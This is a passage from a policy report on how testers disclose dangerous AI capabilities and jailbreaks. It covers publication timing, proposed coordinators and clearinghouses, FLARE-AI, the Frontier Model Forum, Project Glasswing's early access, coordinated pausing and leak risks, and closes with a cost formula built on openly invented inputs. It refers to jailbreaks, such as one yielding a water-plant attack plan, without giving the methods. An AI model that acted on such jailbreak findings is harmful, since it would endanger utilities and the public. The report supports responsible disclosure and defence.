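The case for going public first is strongest when the finding is about the conduct of the people who would otherwise be told first. If a tester has evidence that a developer hid a known danger and that officials helped, advance notice could give both time to destroy records. Protected whistleblower channels may still be safer for an employee, but an outsider may have no channel she can trust.

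### Publishing without notice

A tester can also justify publishing immediately when criminals are already using a technique and ordinary people can protect themselves that day. She should publish a warning and the precautions people can take, but keep the technique private. She can usually email the developer at the same time, since this takes minutes and gives nobody time to block publication.

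Testers don't need to give notice of a result that poses no danger, such as a chatbot's copy of a common textbook passage. They should first check that the method that produced it doesn't also produce something worse.

An unanswered report can also justify publication, but by then the developer has had notice. Barton-Cooper waited ten months before saying publicly that xAI had not answered him. For a serious report, a few weeks would have been enough.

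Publishing a working method for severe harm without notice is indefensible while the method still works. The developer's past behaviour doesn't change this, because the victims would be other people. If a model's weights have been released, fixing the official version doesn't make the method safe to publish, because it will still work on old copies. Announcing a capability without warning is also wrong when defenders could have used a few weeks to prepare, or when the tester hasn't yet checked whether older models can do the same.

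The water-plant researcher therefore has no good reason to publish at once. Nobody appears to be using the plan, the developer can still block it, and water companies need time. If the developer hasn't answered after a few weeks, she can publish the developer's name, the date of her report, the type of system at risk and the results from other models, while keeping the prompts and the plan private.

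## Could a coordinator inform several parties at once?

A coordinator could take one report from a tester and pass it to the developer, officials, rival developers and the people at risk, so the tester wouldn't have to choose who hears first. Several groups have designed such a body, and some of the parts exist, but as of late 2026 nobody appears to run one that handles a dangerous capability from the first report to the last warning. The designers still have to settle how much to tell each recipient and how to make anyone take part.

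### The 2024 proposal

The most detailed design is a 2024 proposal for the coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities, which are abilities that threaten public safety but may also help defenders. It draws on interviews with 66 experts from government, industry, universities and civil society. *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* (Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee, 2024) turns it into a short plan for the US Congress. Finders report the capabilities they discover, a coordinator sorts the reports, and defenders act on them.

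In a fictional case from the proposal, academic researchers test an AI tool before its release and find that it can help design dangerous viruses unlike any on record. DNA-synthesis companies might miss these designs because they screen orders by comparing them with known threats.

1. The researchers tell the developer, which must by law tell the coordinator. If it doesn't, they can go to the coordinator themselves through a whistleblower channel.
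2. The report identifies the model, the tests and their results, the computing power used in training and the developer's precautions. It leaves out the model's design and training methods, which a thief could use to build a rival system.
3. The coordinator's staff check what kind of danger the report describes and how urgent it is. Reports from known evaluators carry an electronic signature that moves them up the queue.
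4. The coordinator sends the report to a standing group of agencies for that type of danger. The health department would probably lead on biology, and the cybersecurity agency CISA on hacking. A threat to hundreds of lives would also go to the president and the National Security Council.
5. The lead agency repeats the test, in this case in a military laboratory, and may ask the developer to limit the tool to vetted users.
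6. Over a longer period, agencies and DNA companies develop screening that doesn't rely on resemblance to known viruses. Other scientists might use the same tool to design vaccines.

This is faster than a chain of private phone calls because everyone in a standing group gets the report in one mailing. But it doesn't inform everyone at once. Although companies can belong to the groups, in this example the DNA companies join only after officials confirm the danger. The delay spares them false alarms but leaves them less time to prepare.

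The plan also depends on attackers not knowing about the capability or not having access to it, so it suits an unreleased model much better than the public chatbot that produced the water-plant plan.

The coordinator's office would have 15 staff and cost about $8 million a year. It would handle 100 to 1,000 reports a year, at $8,000 to $80,000 each, and most would come from five to ten companies. The estimated number of reports may now be too low, since AI has already swamped the volunteers who handle reports of software flaws.

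| Part of the proposal | What exists in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| A federal duty to report dangerous capabilities | None; President Trump revoked an earlier, limited duty in January 2025 |
| A government coordinator | None for capabilities; Gold Eagle, the Treasury-led clearinghouse, handles software flaws |
| Government testers | CAISI, and the NSA for hacking ability |
| Standing groups of agencies for each danger | No public sign of them |
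| A common severity scale | A draft for cyber jailbreaks, written by Anthropic and its partners |
| Legal protection for people who report | Partial, mainly for developers' safety staff in California |
| Clear routes for outsiders at each developer | Concrete ones only at OpenAI and Anthropic |

Kraprayoon and colleagues had warned that a new administration might overturn the reporting duty, and wanted Congress to put it into law. Large companies can partly make up for the missing coordinator by going to agencies directly, as they did over the weaknesses in encryption, but a lone researcher can't expect the same attention from those agencies.

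### A clearinghouse for jailbreaks

The clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose is narrower. It would handle jailbreaks of models that people can already use, and a third-party organisation would run it. Staff would take reports all year, check who sent them, and grade the reports against a standard that all the leading developers had helped write. Outside specialists would check whether the model's answers were dangerous.

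The clearinghouse would then notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo. Afterwards it would pay a bounty funded by the developers, release statistics on how often people jailbreak each model and how long the fixes take, and help the tester publish.

Notifying every affected developer at once stops one of them from keeping a shared weakness to itself, but the clearinghouse must then decide when to end the embargo. Suppose the water-plant jailbreak works on three companies' models. One company fixes it in three days, another in ten, and the third asks for 60. If the clearinghouse waits for everyone, the slowest company decides when the public finds out. If it publishes a summary after 21 days, that company's model is still open to attack, and the summary gives attackers a hint of where to look.

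Barton-Cooper and Gleave say only that the embargo should allow a reasonable time. A fixed limit seems better, with a short extension for a company that names a date for its fix, as Google's Project Zero allows for software. The clearinghouse should also warn defenders directly. Its first notice, as described, goes to developers and governments, so the water companies would depend on an official to pass it on.

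Longpre and Appel's proposed Disclosure Coordination Center would also route reports to companies that supply data, host models or build apps on them. This matters when, for example, a utility uses an assistant that a small software firm has built on a large developer's model. The software firm may be the only one that knows the assistant can operate equipment.

### What FLARE-AI can and can't do

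FLARE-AI is an open-source reporting tool that anyone can try. A tester first answers three questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it deliberately, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. She must then fill in at least six fields and can fill in up to 30. The software suggests recipients based on the affected model, and she chooses which of them receive the report. She can also download the report and send it herself.

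Longpre and colleagues designed it after finding that existing forms asked for between seven and 53 pieces of information. It produces reports in a standard format that other organisations' software can read. At the launch in July 2026, however, Zhu and colleagues described it as a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations.

One of its connections is to CERT/CC, which has coordinated software fixes since 1988. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, staff from CERT/CC and the university's AI security response team review the report, look for the same weakness in other products, and arrange disclosure with the affected companies if the report warrants it. They can also give the flaw a number in the standard catalogue security teams use to track software flaws.

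CERT/CC coordinates, while FLARE-AI is more like a form that sends reports to a list of organisations. It doesn't judge whether a report is true or serious, so if a tester sends a weak report to a dozen organisations, each one has to read it. CERT/CC could check the report once for all of them.

A mailing list is also a poor way to send a working jailbreak that produces weapons instructions. FLARE-AI delivers some reports by email, and its opening questions divert child abuse material but don't cover weapons instructions. A tester with such a jailbreak should use the tool only to report that it exists and how serious it seems, and send the method separately once a recipient has offered a secure way to receive it.

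### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum already passes findings between rival developers. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have taken part in a pilot of the Forum's March 2025 agreement, which limits the use of shared information to safety and security. Without that limit, few of them would show a rival what their models can do.

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks, which have helped them write guidance on how models should answer risky questions about biology and hacking. The Forum also says that sharing has led to concrete improvements at member companies. The Forum hasn't published how many findings members shared or how long they took to act on them, so outsiders can't tell whether members exchange their worst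 problems or only the ones that don't embarrass them.

SpaceXAI and the Chinese developers of open-weight models aren't in the pilot, although a jailbreak may work on their models too. The Forum plans to bring in other companies and is exploring how to share information with governments.

The lack of a government channel mattered in June 2026. Amazon and Anthropic both belonged to the pilot, and Amazon's jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 was the kind of finding it covers. Nobody has said whether the companies used the pilot, but even if they did, it had no way to pass the report to CAISI.

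### Which defenders get early access?

A coordinator can warn defenders about a dangerous capability or let them use it. Anthropic chose the second option in April 2026. Its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was better than nearly all human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Nolan (2026) reported that the company feared more large-scale AI-driven attacks that year. Instead of releasing the model, Anthropic gave it to selected organisations so that they could repair their software.

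Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 partners, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. Many partners used the model for weeks before the public heard of it. Anthropic also offered up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

With their early start, the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic itself had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD. OpenBSD's developers had been among those left out of the Meltdown embargo, but this time they had a patch ready before the announcement.

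But the first group included few power, water or healthcare organisations. Anthropic added about 150 organisations in June, partly to fill those gaps, which meant that many of them started at least eight weeks after the first group. Anthropic looked for organisations where an attack on their software could cause a catastrophe, and estimated that for most of them an attack could affect over 100 million people.

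That is a sensible rule for a small programme, because one supplier's patch can protect thousands of customers. But it excludes almost every town's water company, which has to wait for its suppliers to patch their products and can't use the model to check its own network setup. Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals to need access to such tools. The 200 or so it had chosen by June were at most about one in a thousand of those. It thought rivals would have comparable models within six to 12 months.

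Wider access alone wouldn't solve this, since Anthropic says people now find flaws faster than they can check and patch them. A small utility may benefit more from an engineer who installs updates than from access to a powerful model.

Four Comcast employees argue in a May 2026 paper for Aspen Digital that developers shouldn't make these choices alone. No developer knows all the equipment that critical industries use, they write, and a private selection can favour one company over its competitors. JPMorganChase, for example, was the only bank among Glasswing's named launch partners, so other banks could reasonably ask why. The paper calls for public rules that settle five matters:

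- who is eligible, based on the harm that an attack on them would do
- what participants must do, such as handling the model securely and sharing what they learn
- how access widens over time
- who coordinates the process
- what counts as misuse, and what happens to those responsible

Comcast has a stake in this, because Glasswing's first group also included few communications companies, but the argument is still good. Publishing the criteria would give attackers almost no help, and agreeing in advance on rules for foreign participants might have prevented some of the distrust between Anthropic and US officials over who was using Mythos. Someone would still have to decide whether a hospital or a power company should come first, but rejected applicants would at least know the reason.

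Anthropic moved partway towards this in October 2026, when it expanded its Cyber Verification Program to three levels of access that security teams can apply for. Applications are fairer than invitations, though a water company without a security team probably won't apply.

### Should rival developers pause together?

Rival developers may need to know about a finding because they are about to train or release a model with the same ability. Alaga and Schuett proposed in *Coordinated pausing* (2023) that when one developer discovers a sufficiently dangerous capability, all of them should stop related work. The developer would halt training and release of the model and others like it. Its rivals would hear of the discovery and do the same, restrict similar models already on sale, and hold back related research. Work would resume once the developers understood the capability and had adequate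 safeguards.

A coordinated pause could rest on public pressure, a contract between developers, or a law. Alaga and Schuett particularly like another option, which they think would work better than public pressure and be easier to achieve than a law. Every developer would hire the same auditor, who would test all their models and tell every developer to pause if one model failed.

Competition law is a serious obstacle because it generally forbids rivals to agree to limit what they sell. Under such an agreement, customers would get fewer new models or get them later, and a judge might not accept safety as an excuse. Alaga and Schuett suggest that companies could avoid the problem by each signing a separate contract with a third party, such as an auditor or the Frontier Model Forum, though they say they aren't experts in this area of law. This might not work, because companies can also collude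 through a middleman.

Sharing information is legally easier for developers than jointly pausing work. In 2014, US competition authorities assured companies that exchanging information about cyber threats would not normally break the law. Kraprayoon and colleagues suggest that Congress or the Federal Trade Commission provide similar protection for sharing information about AI safety. With that protection, a coordinator could notify every developer and leave each to decide alone whether to pause.

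Some developers would carry on without pausing, which is what Alaga and Schuett want to prevent. But an automatic pause needs a reliable threshold, and nobody has agreed on one. Amazon's finding about Fable 5 was probably minor, but if it had triggered an automatic pause, several companies' products might have been stopped, because their models could do the same things.

### Theft, leaks and refusals

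A coordinator's files would be worth stealing, and the Shadow Brokers leak showed that even the NSA can lose its secrets. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that collecting flaw reports in one place creates a target, so FLARE-AI doesn't store reports by default. That protects FLARE-AI, but the reports still accumulate with their recipients.

A clearinghouse that grades jailbreaks has to see the methods. The clearinghouse Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose might also store shared data for training developers' filters, which could amount to a library of working attacks. It could keep the methods on computers with no internet connection and put only the date, the affected models and the grade in its everyday records. Deleting old methods would be even safer, but then nobody could test them on later models.

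Each extra recipient could cause a leak, though the damage depends on what that recipient knows. If a coordinator sends the prompts only to the affected developers and CAISI, a leak from the water companies, the largest group, would reveal that the danger exists but not how to reproduce it.

Getting developers and testers to take part is harder. A company may never open the coordinator's report, and a tester who has signed a bounty agreement may not be allowed to use the coordinator. CERT/CC deals with unresponsive software makers by publishing the vulnerability after 45 days. An AI coordinator could likewise publish the developer's name, the severity and the date of the report, without the method.

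When developers discover dangerous capabilities themselves, only a legal duty would make the unwilling ones report them. The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will share less with each other if doing so triggers a duty to report to regulators. That is a fair concern, but lawmakers could avoid it by basing the duty on how dangerous the finding is, whether or not the company has told its rivals.

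A national coordinator may also neglect other countries. The 2024 proposal covers only the United States, and most of the experts consulted on FLARE-AI came from North America and Europe. In software security, many countries and companies have their own response teams, and CERT/CC and others set up an international forum, FIRST, to connect them. AI coordinators could use the same contacts, so that a warning about a Kenyan water plant reaches the Kenyan team. Other governments may still want a coordinator of their own, having seen an American order cut off foreign users of Fable 5 within hours.

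### Who should host it?

| Host | Advantages | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Government agency | Has access to secret intelligence; people take its warnings seriously; a law could let it demand reports | May want the capability for itself; may punish the company that reports |
| Industry body | Already has a working channel between developers | Members control it, and outsiders can't check its work |
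| Independent organisation | Has no product to protect and no hacking mission | Can't force anyone to act; depends on its funders |

Kraprayoon and colleagues preferred a government host and chose the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office. The bureau was already collecting developers' reports and had staff who understood AI hardware. Two years later it issued the order that took Fable 5 offline. A developer with an uncertain finding would now hesitate to send it to an office that can order its product offline by letter.

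CAISI would be a better choice within the government. Kraprayoon and colleagues thought companies might be more willing to report to its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, because it belonged to an agency that doesn't regulate them. But a newspaper reported that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing. If so, the public might never learn what CAISI had received.

The Frontier Model Forum is well placed to spread a fix among its members. It shouldn't decide what the public hears, because its members would be judging their own products.

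Kraprayoon and colleagues treat an independent coordinator as a fallback. They suggest MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, or Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which houses CERT/CC. Anthropic has also said that an independent body might be the ideal home for work like Glasswing in the medium term. An independent coordinator could start without a new law and hire specialists more easily than a government agency.

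CERT/CC seems the best place to start. It already has a link to FLARE-AI, knows how to run an embargo with many companies, and has a publication deadline that makers take seriously. It isn't fully independent, since the US government helped set it up and still funds much of its work. It would also need a partner with biological expertise, because a finding about a virus shouldn't wait in the same queue as a browser fault.

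The water-plant researcher could then send one report to CERT/CC. CERT/CC would pass her prompts to the affected developers and CAISI the same day, and warn the Kenyan response team and the maker of the controllers as soon as someone had repeated her test. She should keep her own copy of the report and not sign anything that would stop her from publishing a summary if CERT/CC doesn't act on it.

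## How can the risks of overreaction, leaks and delayed fixes be weighed?

This report compares the three risks using its own simple formula, with inputs that are plausible but invented. With these inputs, telling the developer first comes out as less harmful than telling a government first. Fairly small changes to the inputs reverse this, and there is little evidence for most of the inputs, so the totals matter less than which facts would change the answer.

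### One formula for three risks

Suppose a tester has jailbroken a model that runs on its developer's servers. The expected cost of a disclosure order is:

*L[1 − (1 − q)^n · e^(−λT)] + ρR*

- *L* is the loss if attackers get the method before a fix.
- *q* is the chance that any one recipient leaks it, and *n* is the number of recipients.
- *λ* is the daily rate at which someone else discovers the method independently, and *T* is the number of days to a fix.
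- *ρ* is the chance of an overreaction, and *R* is what an overreaction costs.

The term *(1 − q)^n* is the chance that no recipient leaks the method, and *e^(−λT)* is the chance that nobody else finds it before the fix. Their product is the chance that the method stays secret until then.

Let *L* be 100, *q* 1 percent, *λ* 0.002 and *R* 40. Telling a government first raises the number of people involved to six, including the developer. It also halves the time to a fix, because officials press for one, but makes overreaction more likely.

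| | Developer first | Government first |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients, *n* | 1 | 6 |
| Days to a fix, *T* | 60 | 30 |
| Chance of overreaction, *ρ* | 1% | 15% |
| Chance that nobody leaks | 0.990 | 0.941 |
| Chance that nobody else finds it | 0.887 | 0.942 |
| Chance that attackers get it before the fix | 12.2% | 11.3% |
| Expected loss from attacks | 12.2 | 11.3 |
| Expected cost of overreaction | 0.4 | 6.0 |
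| **Total** | **12.6** | **17.3** |

The government route is slightly better at keeping the method from attackers. With these inputs, each extra recipient harms secrecy as much as five days of delay. The route's five extra recipients are therefore equivalent to 25 days of delay, but its faster fix saves 30. The developer route is better overall only because officials are more likely to overreact.

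A slow developer loses this advantage. Its total reaches 17.3 when its expected loss from attacks rises to 16.9, which happens when the probability that the method stays secret falls to 0.831. Dividing by 0.99 to remove the leak risk gives *e^(−0.002T)* = 0.839, so *T* is about 88 days. A government that is less likely to overreact can also reverse the ranking. Its expected loss from attacks is 11.3, so its total matches the developer's 12.6 when 40*ρ* is about 1.3, or *ρ* is about 3 percent.

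### Rediscovery and repair

A *λ* of 0.002 gives a 52 percent chance that someone else finds the method within a year. That is well above the yearly rates that the two main studies found for older software, which were about 6 percent and 15 to 20 percent. At the 6 percent rate, the loss is about 2 if the developer is told first and about 12 if the government is, because there is little urgency and extra recipients only add risk.

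AI may have made rediscovery much faster. Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in widely used encryption within months of each other, but they withheld the dates, so outsiders can't calculate a rediscovery rate. If *λ* were twice the invented figure, the two orders would do about the same harm, and at higher values the government route would do less.

The time to a fix varies even more. Studies suggest that software makers release patches faster when they expect publicity. An average would also hide large differences between AI developers. Anthropic had a new filter ready 18 days after the government's order against Claude Fable 5, while xAI apparently never answered a report about chemical weapons.

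The tester can also tell the developer first and a government later. Suppose four developers in five fix a jailbreak in 20 days and the fifth does nothing for a year. If she can tell only the developer, the expected harm is about 14.8. If she tells a government on day 21 whenever there is no fix, and officials get the developer to fix it 30 days later, the expected harm falls to about 8.5. Officials then see only a fifth of the cases, so they have fewer chances to overreact. A bounty contract that forbids her to tell anyone else removes this option.

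### Leaks from Microsoft's early warnings

The best evidence on leaks comes from the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP), which tells security firms about flaws in Microsoft's products before the public hears of them. The firms use the details to update their own products to block attacks. Before the programme began in 2008, defenders and criminals both waited for Microsoft's monthly patches, then raced to work out which flaws had been fixed. The programme had 81 members, according to a Bloomberg report that TechCentral republished in April 2021. The most trusted members sometimes heard about flaws weeks ahead.

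The only leak Microsoft has publicly confirmed happened in 2012. The researcher Luigi Auriemma had found a flaw in Windows' remote desktop feature and sold it to the Zero Day Initiative, Hewlett-Packard's program for buying flaws. Microsoft released a patch on 13 March and learned two days later of public code that could crash unpatched machines. In *Proof-of-Concept Code available for MS12-020*, Wee (2012) wrote for Microsoft that the code appeared to match details the company had given MAPP members under a confidentiality agreement.

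Suspicion fell on the people who had handled the flaw earlier. Auriemma denied any involvement, and the Zero Day Initiative said it was certain it wasn't the source, according to Network Computing's *Microsoft Drops Chinese Vendor After Windows Exploit Leak*. Burt (2012), in *Microsoft Drops Chinese Firm From Vulnerability-Sharing Group*, reported that the code had turned up on a Chinese-language forum. In May, Microsoft expelled a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPTech, for breaching the agreement. Wee (2012), in *MAPP Update*, announced tighter controls but didn't explain how the leak had happened.

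This leak did limited harm, because a patch existed and Microsoft knew of no public code that could take over a machine. The formula would not count the leak if *T* ended when Microsoft released the patch. But users were still exposed until they installed the patch, so for software *T* should run until then.

A suspected leak in 2021 looked much worse. Microsoft told its top MAPP members about a critical flaw in its Exchange email software around 18 February and released the patch on 2 March. In between, hackers broke into a huge number of email systems, many of them in the last weekend of February, and the total passed 60,000. Microsoft blamed a Chinese state group. People familiar with its investigation told Bloomberg that it was examining at least two Chinese companies as possible sources, but Microsoft never publicly confirmed a leak.

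The third case concerned flaws in SharePoint, which organisations use to store and share documents. Researchers discovered the flaws in May 2025. Satter reports in *Microsoft scales back Chinese access to cyber early warning system* that Microsoft notified MAPP members on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July. Microsoft's *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025) dates the first attempted attacks to 7 July, the day before the patch, and blames two Chinese state groups and a third group based in China. Beijing denied involvement.

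Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, by then part of the security company Trend Micro, thought a MAPP leak was the likely cause. SC Media's *Microsoft SharePoint compromise pinned on potential leak* quotes his reasoning that members get the first details two weeks before a patch, and that the attacks began within that period.

The timing is suspicious but doesn't prove a leak. The attackers had almost two months after the May discovery to find the flaws themselves or hear of them some other way. Weak patches may also explain much of the later damage, though not the attempts on 7 July, which came before any patch. heise online's *Gaps in Microsoft SharePoint* reports that attacks from 17 July used flaws Microsoft had already tried to patch, and that the first patches were very easy to get around.

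Microsoft investigated whether its own warnings had tipped off Chinese hackers, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing Whether Cyber Alert Tipped Off Chinese Hackers* (2025). The company wouldn't tell Satter how far the investigation had got, but it stopped giving several Chinese firms sample attack code, which is as useful to attackers as it is to defenders who want to test their protections quickly.

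### Mythos got out twice

In March 2026, while early customers were testing the unreleased Mythos model, Anthropic itself accidentally revealed the model's existence. The software that runs its website made uploaded files public unless someone marked them private. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* that close to 3,000 unpublished files were open to anyone who knew how to request them. Anthropic blamed human error and blocked public access to the files after Fortune magazine alerted it.

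Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities*, quotes one leaked file, a draft announcement of a model "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". The draft also set out a plan to give defenders early access. Readers learned that a dangerous capability existed and roughly how serious it was, but they didn't get the model or a method of attack. The leak probably did little harm beyond embarrassing Anthropic and giving its rivals some warning.

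Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), citing documents and an unnamed person, reports that in April a handful of people in a private online forum gained access to Mythos itself on the day Anthropic announced its limited release, and then used it regularly. Fortune (2026) adds that they got in partly because one of them worked for an outside contractor. A coordinator that counts recipients by organisation will therefore underestimate *n*, because each organisation's staff and contractors can also leak the secret.

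### How likely is a leak?

The Microsoft record suggests that a 1 percent chance of a leak per recipient is too high for an ordinary flaw. If each of the 81 recipients had that chance, 56 percent of the monthly releases would leak. There were about 200 releases from 2008 to 2025, which gave members roughly 16,000 chances to leak. Three leaks were confirmed or suspected, a rate of about 0.02 percent. At that rate, the loss is 11.7 for developer first and 11.9 for government first, nearly a tie.

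But 0.02 percent is probably too low for a finding that a spy agency badly wants. Most of Microsoft's flaws weren't worth betraying the company for, and a careful spy would leave no sign of a leak. The encryption secret that VandeHei described doesn't establish the rate either, because its five known holders would have a 95 percent chance of keeping it secret even if each had a 1 percent chance of leaking it.

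The person who sends the first report doesn't control *n* either, because recipients pass findings on. For example, the NSA briefed its British counterparts about the encryption weaknesses, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026).

The formula also treats each leak as independent, which the Microsoft cases make doubtful. At least 13 Chinese companies had joined MAPP by 2021, all under the same government. Microsoft seems to have recognised this in 2025. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025) quotes a spokesman as saying that the new limits applied in "countries where they're required to report vulnerabilities to their governments". If one such law is the main danger, removing 40 firms that it doesn't bind does little good, and adding a second firm that it does bind does little further harm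 once the first has the details.

### What does alarm cost?

Nobody can estimate *ρ* well, because governments don't publish how many reports they handle without trouble. The Fable 5 shutdown was one possible overreaction, but it might be one among five reports or one among 100. In the worked example, officials would do better than the developer only if they overreacted to fewer than about one report in 30. An agency could measure its own rate by logging every report and having an outsider review its responses a year later.

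The harm from an overreaction is just as uncertain. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how cryptocurrencies plunged and cybersecurity shares soared around the official encryption warnings of December 2026. One US official felt the need to say, "People don't need to hoard food." But rumours that AI was about to solve P versus NP, a mathematical problem with consequences for encryption, had started before the warnings, so part of the alarm would have come anyway.

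Falling prices also overstate the cost to society, since some investors gain when others lose. The warnings probably led some organisations to replace weak encryption sooner, but the formula counts alarm only as a harm, so it underrates any recipient whose warnings lead people to protect themselves.

### When no patch will come

If a capability can't be patched, *T* has no end. Attackers are then certain to get it eventually, and the formula favours whichever recipient overreacts least, even if that recipient warns nobody. That result is plainly wrong, because hospitals and water companies can still prepare if someone warns them.

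A better formula for this case measures preparation:

*L[1 − b(G − w)] + ρR*

Here *G* is the number of days until attackers have a comparable model, *w* is the number of days before defenders are told, and *b* is the share of the damage that each day of preparation prevents. For simplicity, this version leaves out leaks. Suppose *G* is 270 and *b* is 0.25%.

- If the developer hears first and defenders wait 60 days, they have 210 days to prepare and prevent 52.5 percent of the damage. The cost is 47.5 plus 0.4 for overreaction, or 47.9.
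- If a government hears first and warns defenders at once, they have all 270 days and prevent 67.5 percent. The cost is 32.5 plus 6, or 38.5.

Each day that defenders wait for a warning adds 0.25 to the total harm, while telling the developer first subtracts 5.6 because the developer is less likely to overreact. Telling the developer first therefore remains the less harmful option if the developer warns defenders within about 22 days, so the timing of that warning matters more than the choice of first recipient.

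Existing estimates of *G* are short. Anthropic expected rivals to match Mythos within six to 12 months. In August 2026, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft, warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Several of the named companies sell products that would help, so they have an interest in making the threat sound urgent, but Anthropic's experience with Mythos supports their general point.

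There are no good figures for *b*, and it must vary widely. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to replace their own vulnerable encryption by mid-2027, while US government agencies have until 2035 to replace theirs. A small water company with no security staff may not act on nine months' notice unless someone also sends an engineer.

### When the weights are already public

Once a model's weights are public, the developer can't fix the copies already in use. The first formula still works if *T* runs until defenders are ready instead of until the developer has a fix.

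Suppose defenders need 90 days to prepare, and *λ* is 0.004 because anyone can probe the model in private. If the tester tells the developer and defenders hear 60 days later, *T* is 150 and the cost is about 46. If she tells a government that warns them immediately, *T* is 90 and the cost is about 40. If only one government office sees the method and everyone else gets a general warning, the cost falls to about 37.

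These figures assume that the government warns people. If it keeps the finding for its own use, defenders wait longer than they would if the developer had been told first, and telling the government first loses its only advantage.

### Harms too large to average

Expected cost is a reasonable guide when losses are moderate and happen often enough to even out. A method for making a dangerous virus is different, because a single leak could kill a great many people and nothing could undo it. If *L* is 10,000 instead of 100, the original formula gives a lower expected cost for telling the government first (1,139) than for telling the developer first (1,220). But if *q* is then 1.2 percent instead of 1 percent, telling the developer first has the lower expected cost. No one knows *q* that precisely, so the formula can't show which option is better.

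For such a finding, the tester should focus on lowering the chance of catastrophe by sending the method only to people who need it to check or fix the problem. She should also accept a higher risk of overreaction than she would for an ordinary jailbreak. Nobody can take back a published method, but a company can recover from a few weeks without its model, as Anthropic did.

But anyone can claim a huge *L*. If an unsupported claim of mass death outweighed every other concern, officials could justify shutting down any model after any report. The tester therefore needs evidence that the method works and provides real uplift. A specialist can often check this evidence within days.
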